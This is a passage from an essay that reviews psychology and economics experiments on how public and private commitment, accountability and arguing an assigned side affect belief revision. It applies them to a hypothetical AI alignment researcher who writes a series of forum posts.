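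This design offers a rough benchmark for belief revision, which the line experiment lacked. If a person hears two sets of arguments and remembers both, the order shouldn't matter. If the first message keeps its advantage only because people committed themselves after hearing it, it has too much influence. But people who make no commitment don't necessarily meet the benchmark either. Most groups in Hovland and Mandell's study leaned toward whichever side they had heard last, and committing after the first side might offset some of that tendency.

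The researcher with the series has a similar problem with the order in which she met the arguments. She spent months on the arguments for her plan and published them before she heard the main objection. If she had heard it while she was still choosing a topic, the objection would have been just as strong, and she might have spent those months on something else.

Some of the clearest differences between public and private commitment appear in behavior. *Using Commitment to Reduce Energy Consumption in Iowa City*, a summary on CBSM, a website about encouraging environmentally friendly behavior, describes a study in which researchers visited homes, explained how to save energy and asked residents to commit to doing so. Residents who were told that their names would appear in publicity about the results cut their energy use by 10 to 20%, and the change lasted through the year that researchers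 monitored the meters. Residents who committed privately showed no significant reduction.

People could keep this pledge, like other pledges, without changing their beliefs. The private pledge was also probably not strictly private, since residents made it during a visit from the researchers. The comparison is probably between an audience of one or two people and an audience of the whole town.

### Attacks on a view that people have acted on

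In an experiment by Charles Kiesler and Sakumura, people who were paid less for acting on their beliefs better resisted a counterargument. Only the size of the payment differed, so the result supports the idea that commitment itself reduces revision, apart from any effect an audience may have.

Kiesler later reported a stronger reaction, known as a boomerang effect, in which an attack on a cause seems to have increased people's support for it. In a field study in his 1971 book *The Psychology of Commitment*, women who had signed a petition and then received a leaflet attacking its cause became more willing to volunteer for that cause.

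An attack on a plan can sometimes justify more confidence in it. If a well-informed critic spends a week on the researcher's plan and finds only a weak objection, the plan has survived a serious search for flaws. By Bayes' rule, the researcher should then raise her estimate above 70%, provided that weak objections are more common when a plan is sound than when it is flawed. A strong objection should never raise her confidence, so if she becomes more devoted to the plan after reading one, something other than the evidence is influencing her.

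The petition study doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed in this way. A person can respond to an attack by deciding that the cause needs more help, without changing her opinion of its merits. Signing a petition is also both written and public, since the person collecting signatures can see the name.

*Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (1964) reported the opposite mismatch between belief and action. It tried to explain why persuasion sometimes changes people's opinions without changing what they do, and found this pattern only among people who had committed themselves to an opposing position before hearing the message. The message affected the behavior of people who had made no such commitment.

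Greenwald described an earlier study in which a message telling junior high school pupils that learning vocabulary was important raised both their ratings of its importance and the amount of work they did on difficult vocabulary problems. In the later design, pupils first wrote down their own preference and their reasons for it, then heard a message opposing it.

If adults behave like this, we may miss the main harm of commitment by looking for stubborn beliefs. The researcher might read the comment, agree with it, and correctly lower her confidence from 70% to 44%, saying so in a public reply. She might still write the fourth post more or less as planned and spend the next year on the work it describes. The experiment also fits poorly with the simplest version of the claim about commitment, because the people who had committed themselves did change their beliefs.

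### Estimating peas in a bowl

In all these experiments, it is hard to say how much people should have revised their judgments. Falk and Zimmermann avoided this problem in an experiment separate from the letter-counting task they used to test their signaling model. They asked a question with a known answer and gave people helpful information.

Participants at the University of Bonn sat around a table and estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. They earned ten euros for an estimate within 5% of the truth and lost 50 cents for every five percentage points of error. Of the 54 participants, 28 wrote down an estimate, and the experimenter came over and recorded it. They then received a sheet explaining that the average guess in such tasks is often fairly accurate, and that an earlier group, paid in the same way, had averaged 2,615. No participant knew in advance that they would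 get this information. The 28 could then revise their estimates, and only the final one counted. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing until they had read the sheet.

Only five of the 28 people who committed themselves had a first estimate closer to the true count of 3,000 than the helpful figure of 2,615. Yet many of the 28 stayed at or near their first estimate. About 28% of their final answers were within 300 of the helpful figure, compared with 54% among people who had written nothing beforehand. Their final answers were also, on average, 512 peas further from the truth than the other group's.

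We can work out roughly how far they should have moved. Suppose a participant's first estimate was 1,500, and she thought that the earlier group had ten members who were about as good at this as she was. Her own guess then deserves the same weight as each of theirs, or one part in eleven, which gives

(1,500 + 10 × 2,615) / 11 ≈ 2,514

The earlier group had 61 members, though the sheet didn't include this number. With it, the same calculation gives about 2,597. Keeping her original 1,500 would earn her five euros, while copying the figure on the sheet would earn her nine. So she could do well without any calculation if she was willing to trust the group more than herself.

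The sample was small, and the estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800. Falk and Zimmermann ran two tests of the difference in how closely people followed the figure. An ordinary regression gave a p-value below 0.02, but a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to a few wild guesses, gave one just under 0.07. The evidence for a difference in accuracy was stronger, with p-values below 0.01 and 0.03. These results are suggestive, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the effect.

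Falk and Zimmermann assumed that both groups formed an estimate and only one stated it. But someone who has merely looked at a bowl of peas may have no number in mind beyond "a lot". When the sheet arrives, 2,615 is almost all she has to go on, so she follows it closely. Part of the gap might therefore come from forming an estimate, whether or not one commits to it. They did consider the related possibility that people who had to write something down tried harder and so had better reason to trust themselves. They replied that more effort should have made these people's final answers more accurate, but the answers were less accurate. This addresses the effort explanation but doesn't show that the other group had formed an estimate.

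The design also can't separate the effect of writing an estimate down from the effect of having it seen, because everyone who wrote a first estimate knew that the experimenter had recorded it. The study therefore resembles a comparison between a researcher who has posted a view and one who has kept it in their head, with no equivalent of one who has written it in a private notebook.

In *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018), Falk and Zimmermann again found that asking people to write down an initial estimate before they received further information made their final beliefs substantially less accurate. They also investigated the cause and concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explained the results well. In 2011 they had put more emphasis on observers, although their model allowed for a person who judges herself. If the later conclusion is right, writing a judgment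 in a private notebook has some of the same effect as posting it publicly. However, the second study adds less support than an independent replication would, because it has the same authors and makes the same basic comparison.

Even a casual first statement can affect a later decision. In another of the 2011 experiments, Falk and Zimmermann gave 64 students a ten-minute survey in which they asked half of them how much of 15 euros they would hypothetically give to charity. Everyone then received 15 euros and a real opportunity to donate. Students who hadn't answered the hypothetical question gave 7.63 euros on average. Those who had answered it named 4.27 euros on average and then gave 5.38. About two-thirds of this second group gave exactly the amount they had named.

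Falk and Zimmermann had expected people to exaggerate their generosity, and were surprised that the hypothetical answers were so low. They suggest that giving seemed more concrete in the real decision because it came with a list of well-known charities. If so, the second group had a reason to reconsider, but most didn't, even though nobody had praised their survey answers or built anything on them. An author's passing remark in an early post, such as one about which approaches are hopeless, might influence her later judgment in the same way, even though it was never part of her argument.

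Stating a general principle may also affect judgments about particular cases. Falk and Zimmermann asked 48 students whether they would approve of imprisoning a murderer for life with no chance of release, and 44 (92%) said yes. Another 47 students first had to say whether they agreed that everybody deserves a second chance, including dangerous criminals. Only 32 of them (68%) then approved of the life sentence. Students in the second group may have wanted to be consistent with their first answer. But the first question also reminded them of an argument for mercy, and some may have been persuaded by it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Both effects could influence someone who writes a post about general principles and later one about a particular proposal.

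### When resistance helps

Commitment made people more accurate about lines and less accurate about peas. These results are compatible if commitment simply reduces the weight that people give to whatever arrives afterwards. If a person's final estimate is an average of her first judgment and the new information, we can write

final estimate = (1 − w) × first judgment + w × new information

where w is the weight on the new information, between 0 and 1. Commitment lowers w. Whether that is good or bad depends on which of the two was closer to the truth.

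With a w of 0.9, the participant whose first estimate was 1,500 would move to about 2,504 after seeing the helpful figure of 2,615. With a w of 0.2, she would move only to 1,723. If the sheet had instead given a misleading figure of 500, she would drop to 600 with a w of 0.9, but only to 1,300 with a w of 0.2. Being more stubborn would therefore make her final estimate almost 800 peas less accurate in the first case and 700 peas more accurate in the second.

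The benchmark for revision already accounts for bad arguments, so someone who follows it doesn't need commitment to protect her from them. In the opening example, one in five sound plans attracts a serious objection anyway, which is part of why the researcher's confidence should fall only to 44%. If she discounts the objection further because she has published three posts, she is discounting it twice. Commitment would improve her judgment on average only if she would otherwise be too easily persuaded. Some people are, and a new author facing a sharp critic might well be one of them.

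The first judgment was also much better in the line task than in the pea task, because people can see which line is longer, but hardly anyone can look at a bowl and tell that it holds 3,000 peas. An alignment agenda whose ideas are still forming seems closer to the pea task, because its author can't check her first estimate and has good reason to expect it to be rough. However, one commenter isn't the average of 61 people. A commenter may have misread the post or have a rival plan, and the objection may be no more reliable than the view it attacks.

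People who are unsure of their own judgment should usually give more weight to other people's, provided the others are in a better position to know. Deutsch and Gerard found that students who wrote nothing down did tend to follow the majority more when they were working from memory. Face to face, they conformed an average of 4.08 times from memory and 3.00 times with the lines in view. Students who wrote their answers on unsigned sheets showed no such pattern, conforming an average of 0.75 times from memory and 0.92 times with the lines in view. The groups were small, but writing an answer down seems to have held students to it about as firmly when they had more reason to doubt it. This did no harm in that experiment, because the majority was wrong in both sets of trials.

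Committees face the same trade-off, and Falk and Zimmermann mention committee procedures as one application of their work. Suppose five reviewers are assessing the researcher's plan. If each writes down a verdict before the discussion, a confident first speaker can't sway the others so easily. But a reviewer who has written "sound" may then be slow to respond when a colleague points out the false assumption. A chair could instead ask each reviewer to list strengths and weaknesses before the discussion and give a verdict only afterward. This would preserve most of the independent thinking while giving the reviewers less to defend.

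## Experiments on learning of the audience before or after taking a position

The chair's procedure puts the reasons before the verdict. Psychologists have tested that order in research on accountability, which means expecting to have to justify one's views to someone. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, break accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. The researcher is accountable to her readers only if she expects them to ask for her reasons and to think less of her if the reasons are poor.

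### Listing reasons before or after giving an opinion

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Participants rated each policy on scales such as "unfair" to "fair" and wrote down their thoughts about it. Some wrote their thoughts before giving their ratings, and others wrote them afterward.

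One group expected no audience. Its members used code numbers instead of names, and the experimenter told them that the data would go to researchers at another institution. Everyone else expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some knew nothing about their partner's views, and others heard that their partner was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. All of them learned about the discussion before they gave any opinion, so the experiment compares thinking before and after taking a position, not early and late warning of an audience.

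Two scorers rated the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric would score 1. Someone who felt certain crimes deserve it, but worried about executing an innocent person, would score 3. The table gives average complexity, and also average opinion on a 7-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, ratings first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, ratings first |
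|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People who wrote their thoughts before rating, for a partner whose views they didn't know, showed the most complex thinking. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, because people try to anticipate objections and allow for them in the view they are about to state. An audience had the opposite effect on people who had already given their ratings, and they spent their time thinking of reasons why they were right. Hardly anyone scored high on the 7-point scale, so the difference between 2.05 and 1.39 is larger than it looks. The paper's test statistic implies a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations.

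The anonymous group's results are relevant to the researcher with the notebook. These participants' thoughts were about equally complex whether they reported them before or after taking a position. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that taking a position would simplify people's thinking even without an audience, though less than with one. On this measure, commitment made people defensive only when they expected to have to justify their position.

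But ticking a few scales under a code number is a very slight commitment, and much easier to forget than a dated entry in one's own notebook. Private commitment may also have led people to collect supporting reasons, though without making their reasoning any simpler. Most participants leaned liberal, and anonymous participants listed 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue if they had already given their ratings, compared with 1.75 if they hadn't. That increase is at least as large as the average increase among people who expected an audience. The paper reports a test of it only across all the groups together, however, so it is weak evidence.

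Participants who knew their partner's views moved toward them, in both directions, if they wrote down their thoughts before giving their ratings, but not if they gave their ratings straight away. This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to shift toward the audience automatically, whether or not they had time to think. Perhaps people talked themselves into the partner's position by imagining how the partner would argue for it. In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that he and his colleagues use the term "elastic-band shifts" for opinions that move toward an audience and return once it has gone. The 1989 experiment measured opinions only once, so it can't show whether these shifts would have reversed.

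The participants also received no new evidence. The experiment shows how people think when they expect to be challenged, which may or may not predict how far they revise their views when the challenge arrives. If your discussion partner is going to see your ratings, spending a few minutes preparing to defend them is sensible, and you might still give way in the discussion.

### Hearing about the audience too late

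In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock compared the effects of telling people before or after they saw evidence from a murder trial that they would be accountable for their judgments. People in such tasks tend to show a primacy effect, giving more weight to the evidence they see first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability removed this effect and improved people's memory of the evidence. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a later review by Tetlock, the benefit appeared only when people knew they would be accountable before they saw the evidence.

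People who learned of the audience after reading the evidence had read it without an audience in mind, and a late warning couldn't change that. They weren't necessarily defending a position. So people can learn of an audience too late either because they have finished reading or because they have taken a position. A forum author can deal with the first problem by rereading her sources with a critic in mind, but this won't help much with the second if she rereads them looking for support.

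*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed such experiments to identify when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability reduces bias only under narrow conditions. People need to learn of the audience before they form an opinion, and they shouldn't know its views. They should expect it to be well informed and to care more about how they reached their judgment than about what they concluded. Tetlock summarized this in the interview with Beck by saying that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

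People under pressure to justify themselves can also take too much into account. Tetlock and Boettger asked students to predict another student's grades. Some participants learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned details that a separate group had judged irrelevant, such as that he was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Irrelevant details generally make people's predictions less extreme, and having to justify their predictions strengthened this effect. Accountable participants also responded more to extra information that was relevant, so accountability didn't simply make them cautious. They used more of the information they were given but were no better at telling which parts mattered.

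For an author, that would mean changing her view in response to objections that don't justify it. The researcher might be so anxious to satisfy every critic that she lowers her confidence from 70% to 60% over the comment that her plan might fail on much more capable systems, which people could say about almost any plan. This is the opposite of lock-in, and an author could make both errors over a series of posts by revising her views too much on minor points and too little on the central one.

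Outside the usual laboratory tasks, the results are mixed. *Do the Right Thing* studied advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement and found that accountability could lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. In an experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues describe, decision makers put the most additional resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board. An author whose next grant depends on the readers who are criticizing her may be in a similar position.

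*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger test that qualifies the advice about process. The study randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, for following guidelines on good forecasting, for both or for neither. They could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and could change their forecasts at any time. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for following the guidelines, and the difference grew over time, although the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

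These forecasters had put a number on record but still had good reason to change it, since sticking to a bad forecast would make them less accurate. The tournament could reward accuracy because its questions were resolved within months. The questions in an alignment agenda usually take longer, so its author is mostly held accountable for her reasoning, which was the less effective kind of accountability in this study. She could get some of the benefit of accountability for accuracy by attaching dated predictions to her posts, such as whether a method will work on a small model within a year.

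### Committing to a test

A dated prediction is also a commitment. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Virginia, Ebersole (2019) found that commitment can increase belief revision, whereas the commitments discussed so far mostly slowed it. In the first two studies (1a and 1b), people worked on a set of difficult anagrams and reported a prediction of how well they would do, either before or after the task. Predictions made beforehand were further from actual performance, and the people who made them changed their beliefs about their own verbal ability more.

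Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a result as more predictable once it is known, would explain this. Someone who predicts that she will solve 15 of 20 anagrams and then solves eight has an error of seven to explain. If nobody asks for her prediction until afterward, she may sincerely report that she had expected about ten, which leaves her little to learn from the result.

The next four studies looked into the cause:

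- Study 2 found the strongest effect among people who directly tested their own predictions.
- In Study 3, how much people changed their beliefs was related to how valid they thought the anagram task was. Presumably, deciding that a test is a poor one is a way to avoid learning from it.
- Study 4 checked whether people who predicted first only seemed to change more because they misremembered how they had originally rated their verbal ability. It found no support for this.
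- Study 5 traced the extra revision to the larger gap between prediction and result.

Ebersole's Study 6 is closest to the problem of judging an objection. People evaluated new scientific studies, and some committed to an evaluation before they knew the results. People normally rate a study more highly when it agrees with their beliefs. Among those who committed first, Ebersole found no relation between initial beliefs and evaluations, and they also revised their beliefs more.

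These results seem hard to reconcile with the pea experiment, in which people who wrote down an estimate followed helpful information less, but committing to a conclusion differs from committing to a test. A researcher who writes that her plan is sound has committed to a conclusion, and she stays consistent by keeping that belief. If she instead commits to a test, by saying in advance what its result will mean for her claim, and the result goes against her, she can stay consistent only by giving up some of the belief. The anagram predictions mixed the two kinds of commitment, since people committed to a number but couldn't go on defending it once they had counted their answers.

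Ebersole compared committing before with committing after, so we can't tell from those comparisons whether an audience would strengthen the effect. More revision also isn't always better. One set of anagrams is limited evidence of anyone's verbal ability, and some participants may have changed their minds too much.

Scientists already use a version of this idea called preregistration, in which they fix their questions and analysis plan before they see the results. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, argue for it partly as a remedy for hindsight bias. (This is the same Ebersole, and Nosek advised the dissertation.) The evidence from working scientists is less encouraging than the dissertation. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, observe that preregistration spread without evidence that it prevents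 bias. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias*, asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. Rubin reports in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* that the correlation between these ratings and having preregistered was −0.01.

With 351 people, a true correlation much stronger than 0.1 in either direction is unlikely. But the presenters chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that hid an effect. The study also measured how surprising people found their results rather than how much they changed their beliefs, so it is stronger evidence against hindsight bias as a general explanation than against Ebersole's findings about revision.

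### From the first post to the fifth

None of these experiments followed an author through a series of posts, so applying them to a researcher who writes one is inference. Before her first post, she is in roughly the position of the participants who wrote down their thoughts before stating their opinions. She knows that critics, many of them well informed, will read the post, and she hasn't yet told them anything. She probably already believes in her plan, but plenty of people in the 1989 experiment must have had opinions about capital punishment, and they could still think self-critically before stating them. Her situation is less than ideal if she has read the forum for years, because she then knows what its regular readers tend to think and may drift toward their views instead of looking for her own mistakes.

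By the fifth post, her readers have four statements of her position, so she is more like the people who had already given their ratings. If the results apply to her, she will respond defensively in March to the same critics who made her careful in January. The effect should be weaker for new claims in the fifth post, because she hasn't committed herself on them and can still think about them openly. It should be stronger for what she carries over from earlier posts, including the assumption that the commenter attacked.

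She could have used the first post to commit to a test as well as a conclusion. She might have named the assumption that mattered most and written that a convincing argument against it would take her from 70% to below 50%. When the comment arrived, she could still have decided that the argument wasn't convincing, much as people might dismiss the anagrams as a poor test. But if she had accepted it and moved only to 66%, any reader could have pointed out that she had broken her own rule. A rule like this covers only the objections an author can foresee, and the most damaging one often isn't among them.

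## Experiments on arguing for an assigned side

By her fifth post, the researcher will probably be more confident in her plan than most of her readers are. Writing the posts may have made her more confident, but she may also have written them because she was already confident, or because she knows things that her readers don't. A survey of authors couldn't distinguish these explanations, since nearly all of them chose to argue for something they believed. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning people a side to argue. The two sides then start with the same beliefs on average, so a gap that opens between them must come from the assignment and what people did because of it.

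Random assignment also helps us judge how far beliefs should move. A coin toss that assigns someone a side is no evidence about which side is right, so good reasoners on the two sides should still agree, on average, after the toss.

### Improvised speeches and tailored descriptions

The psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King ran two early experiments, starting with *The Influence of Role Playing on Opinion Change* (1954). They had people improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with, and found that the speakers' private opinions moved toward it, further than those of people who only listened or who read out a prepared speech. Coming to believe a position more because one has had to argue for it is called self-persuasion. The larger shift among improvisers suggests that much of the effect comes from thinking up the arguments, but a later experiment, *Effect of situational and personality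 variables on improvisation and attitude change*, found no relation between how much speakers improvised and how much their attitudes changed.

Tailoring a description to an audience can have a similar effect. In a method that Higgins and Rholes introduced in 1978, participants read about a man whose behavior is ambiguous. For example, he rarely changes his mind, which could make him persistent or stubborn. They then describe him to someone they believe likes or dislikes him. People describe him more favorably when they believe the listener likes him, and their later recall of the original text is biased in the same direction. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that Higgins and Rholes found this bias even in people who first tried to recall the text two weeks later, but not in people who expected to describe the man and never did.

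The saying-is-believing effect has replicated fairly often, though Higgins co-wrote three of the five follow-up papers that Echterhoff and colleagues list. Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect*, found it again in China, both online and face to face. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* tested messages to a group and found no overall effect of the audience's attitude. People's impressions shifted only when the group seemed both united and trustworthy. There doesn't appear to be a large preregistered replication of the original experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

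The audience seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment described in *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021), some participants were paid to tailor their descriptions to a listener and others exaggerated for fun. Both groups tailored more than usual, yet their memories showed no bias. In *The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality*, students tailored their descriptions of an employee both to a fellow student and to a company board member, but their memories were biased only when the listener was a fellow student. Echterhoff and colleagues also found that the bias disappeared when participants learned that the listener had failed to identify the man they had described. People apparently come to believe what they said when they trust the listener's judgment and think the message got through.

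If the same holds on a forum, praise from peers the researcher respects would change her memory of the evidence more than a funder's approval would. But the participants had no opinion of the man before they learned what the listener thought of him, whereas she had a view of her plan before anyone read about it. *Project P9*, a German research project on this memory bias, set out to test the prediction that confidence in one's own earlier judgment limits the bias.

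### Four debating tournaments

In a much larger test, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022, *Self-Persuasion*) ran field experiments at four international debating competitions, two in person and two online. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and debated 19 motions, on subjects such as geoengineering and the regulation of technology companies. In each round, the organizers announced a motion and randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, without research, and then debated for about an hour.

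Debaters filled in one survey at the start of the tournament, another between preparing and speaking, and a third after each debate but before hearing who had won. Schwardmann and colleagues measured three things, which are easiest to follow with one of the actual motions, "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement":

- For factual beliefs, debaters gave the probability that a convenient fact was true. Here it was that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. If true, it would help the side that regretted free movement.
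- For confidence in the side, they gave the probability that teams supporting the motion would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating it. Leaving out their own room meant that they were judging the case and not their own skill.
- For attitudes, they divided up to ten euros between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement.

The researchers paid debaters for accuracy on the first two measures. If a debater reported a probability of r percent, her chance of winning a prize was

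1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A debater does best under this rule by reporting what she believes. Someone who thinks a statement is 63% likely has a 76.7% chance of the prize if she reports 63, but only 69.9% if she exaggerates to 89. The answers were also confidential, so this comes close to the anonymous bet that could tell a changed belief from a show of consistency.

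At the start of the tournament, the two sides' factual beliefs were practically identical. The table shows the gaps between the sides after they prepared and after they debated. A positive gap means debaters favored their assigned side.

| Measure | Gap before the debate | Same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 (online only) |
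| Charity allocation (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Fifteen minutes of preparation therefore moved the first two measures by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked one debater from each side at random, the one arguing for the motion would hold the more favorable belief about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if preparation had no effect. The charity result was not statistically significant overall before the debate. It was significant at the two in-person tournaments but absent at the online ones, where the question came last and debaters may have rushed it.

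These gaps compare people arguing for a motion with people arguing against it, so they are larger than the distance either side moved. The online tournaments' adjudicators, who answered the same factual questions but had no side to argue, gave answers roughly midway between the two, so each side had moved only three or four points. If the researcher moved as far while preparing her first post, her confidence would rise from 70% to about 73.5%, and the commenter's objection would then lower it to 48% instead of 44%.

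The effect also varied widely by topic. For factual beliefs, it ranged from slightly negative on one motion to about 0.8 standard deviations on another, so the average is a poor guide to any one topic, including AI alignment.

### Comparison with the laboratory

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven laboratory studies, which had an average effect of 0.87 standard deviations. Their own three measures averaged 0.18, about 21% of the laboratory effect, or about 28% without the charity measure. To explain the gap, they suggest that journals may have favored striking laboratory results and that experimenters may have picked topics likely to divide people. The comparison is only rough, because the laboratory tasks varied a lot, from wage bargaining to recommending investments for a commission.

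In one of those studies, the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave people the materials of a fictitious trial and had them negotiate a settlement. Some learned which side they would represent before reading the materials, and others only afterward. Opponents who knew their sides while reading disagreed more about what a judge would award and what would be fair. A 2019 replication found effects about half as large but still sizable. The researcher has probably done much of her reading with a side in mind too, since she had already settled on her plan.

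### Opposing arguments, experience and money

After an hour of argument, the debaters had heard the case for both sides. If they had weighed both cases evenly, the gap between the two sides should have shrunk. The factual gap narrowed slightly and the other two widened slightly, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller reduction.

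Debaters paid some attention to their opponents. At the online tournaments, the number of good arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. They also reported a more balanced set of arguments than before, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were just refusing to admit defeat. Like the people who wrote down a first estimate of the number of peas in a bowl, they may have taken in the new information but given it too little weight.

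At the end of the online tournaments, debaters answered the factual questions from the first survey again. Schwardmann and colleagues report in an online appendix that the gap between the two sides was still about four points, even for debates held the day before. Any wish to repeat their original answers would have narrowed the gap, so this is a fairly demanding test, though it covers only a day.

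The bias in factual beliefs was smaller among experienced debaters. The gap was about four points among those with more than the median number of years in debating, compared with ten among the rest, and past success made a similar difference. Neither experience nor success clearly affected debaters' confidence in their assigned side. Experience was not randomly assigned, however, so the smaller bias may arise because people less prone to it are more likely to stay in debating.

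At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize didn't reduce the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about nine points to five, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. These results are weaker evidence of stubbornness than the tenfold increase suggests, because the debaters never had much to gain from correcting themselves. The researchers estimate that the debaters' errors cost them an average of 19 cents when the prize was 5 euros and 2 euros when it was 50.

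The adjudicators, most of whom know competitive debating well, predicted the bias. They expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs online, and the actual gap was 7.8. Their prediction for confidence was within a point of the result. The debaters showed the bias even though they belong to the same community. Only 19% of those who guessed at the study's purpose came close to its main hypothesis, and excluding that 19% barely changed the pre-debate results for beliefs and confidence.

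### How arguing changes belief

In their 15 minutes of preparation, debaters came up with an average of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. This is a sensible way to prepare a speech, but a debater makes a mistake if she then judges the motion by the arguments she has and forgets that she was mostly looking for ones that supported her side.

Suppose that someone treats each argument she knows as evidence of 1.2 to 1 for its side. If she has one more in favor than against, she will move from 50% to about 55%. She should stay at 50% if an equal search on both sides would have turned up equal numbers. An author who works on one case for months could end up with a much larger surplus. With five extra arguments, she would go from 70% to about 85% by the same reasoning, without having learned anything that favored her plan. (Real arguments overlap, so a fifth one would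 usually deserve less weight than the first.)

Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this lopsided collection of arguments could explain 14% of the bias in factual beliefs, 44% in confidence and 58% in the charity allocations. The 44% is the most trustworthy, because the share for factual beliefs rests on an estimate that could easily be zero and the charity effect was not significant. All three figures also depend on a strong assumption, because the tournaments randomly assigned sides but not the number of arguments. A debater who had already come to favor her side may have found arguments for it more easily.

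Most of the shift in factual beliefs therefore has some other cause. One theory is that people deceive themselves because sincere speakers are more persuasive. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side before the tournament scored slightly higher, but the result was marginally significant. It also doesn't show that anyone changed their beliefs to win.

### What carries over to a series of posts

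The researcher prepares for much longer than 15 minutes, usually with nobody arguing the other side. She decides which papers to read, which objections to answer and which experiments to describe. Each choice may be reasonable for someone explaining a plan, but together they could leave her with many more reasons for it than against. When the commenter attacks her assumption, she will have plenty of replies ready, but their number reflects the effort she put into preparing, so it isn't good evidence that the assumption is sound.

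Nobody knows whether the bias would keep growing in someone who writes a series over months. It might level off after the first hour, or shrink if she uses the time to look for objections, which debaters had little time to do. The debaters also got new motions and new sides throughout the weekend. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics did and didn't fit the motion fell from 4.6 points before the debate to 1.4 after it. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because many were arguing against their own leanings. Nobody assigns the series writer the other side, so she would have to take it up deliberately, for instance by writing the best case she can against her plan.

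She chose her side and the debaters didn't, so she may be under more pressure to stick to it than they were. But she may have chosen her plan because it looked better than the alternatives, and the confidence she gained from that comparison is legitimate. Random assignment removes this source of confidence, so she can't use the debaters' results to work out how much of her own to discount. Debaters are also trying to win, and Schwardmann and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to discussions in which people are trying to agree. Some forum threads fit that description better than others.

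The tournaments didn't vary publicity, since every debater expected to speak in front of opponents and adjudicators. The gap in beliefs opened before anyone had made a speech, so preparing a case was enough to shift beliefs, at least among people who expected an audience. An hour of defending the case in public made no clear difference, but debaters also heard the other side's arguments during that hour, which could have hidden an effect of speaking publicly. To test whether expecting an audience matters, experimenters could have some debaters prepare a case for the usual audience and others prepare the same case knowing that nobody would ever hear it.

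## Experiments that separate inner discomfort from concern for appearances

Psychologists have tried to remove the audience, or at least its influence, from experiments on induced compliance, in which people say or write something they don't believe. The researcher believed what she wrote in her first three posts, but she may not believe what she writes in her fourth. If the comment has lowered her confidence to 44% and she writes the post as planned, she will be choosing to argue for a plan she now thinks is probably flawed. Her stated confidence might then rise again, and we would want to know whether her belief had risen too.

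### One dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) gave 71 male Stanford students an hour of deliberately dull work. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of 12 spools, and half an hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then explained that some participants were told beforehand that the tasks were fun, by an assistant who pretended to have just finished them. The experimenter said this assistant couldn't come, and offered some students one dollar and others twenty (more than $200 today) to fill in and stay on call for the future. The students then praised the tasks to a waiting woman who was secretly working for the experimenters. A control group did the same work but didn't have to praise it to anyone.

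An interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in then asked for ratings from −5 to +5.

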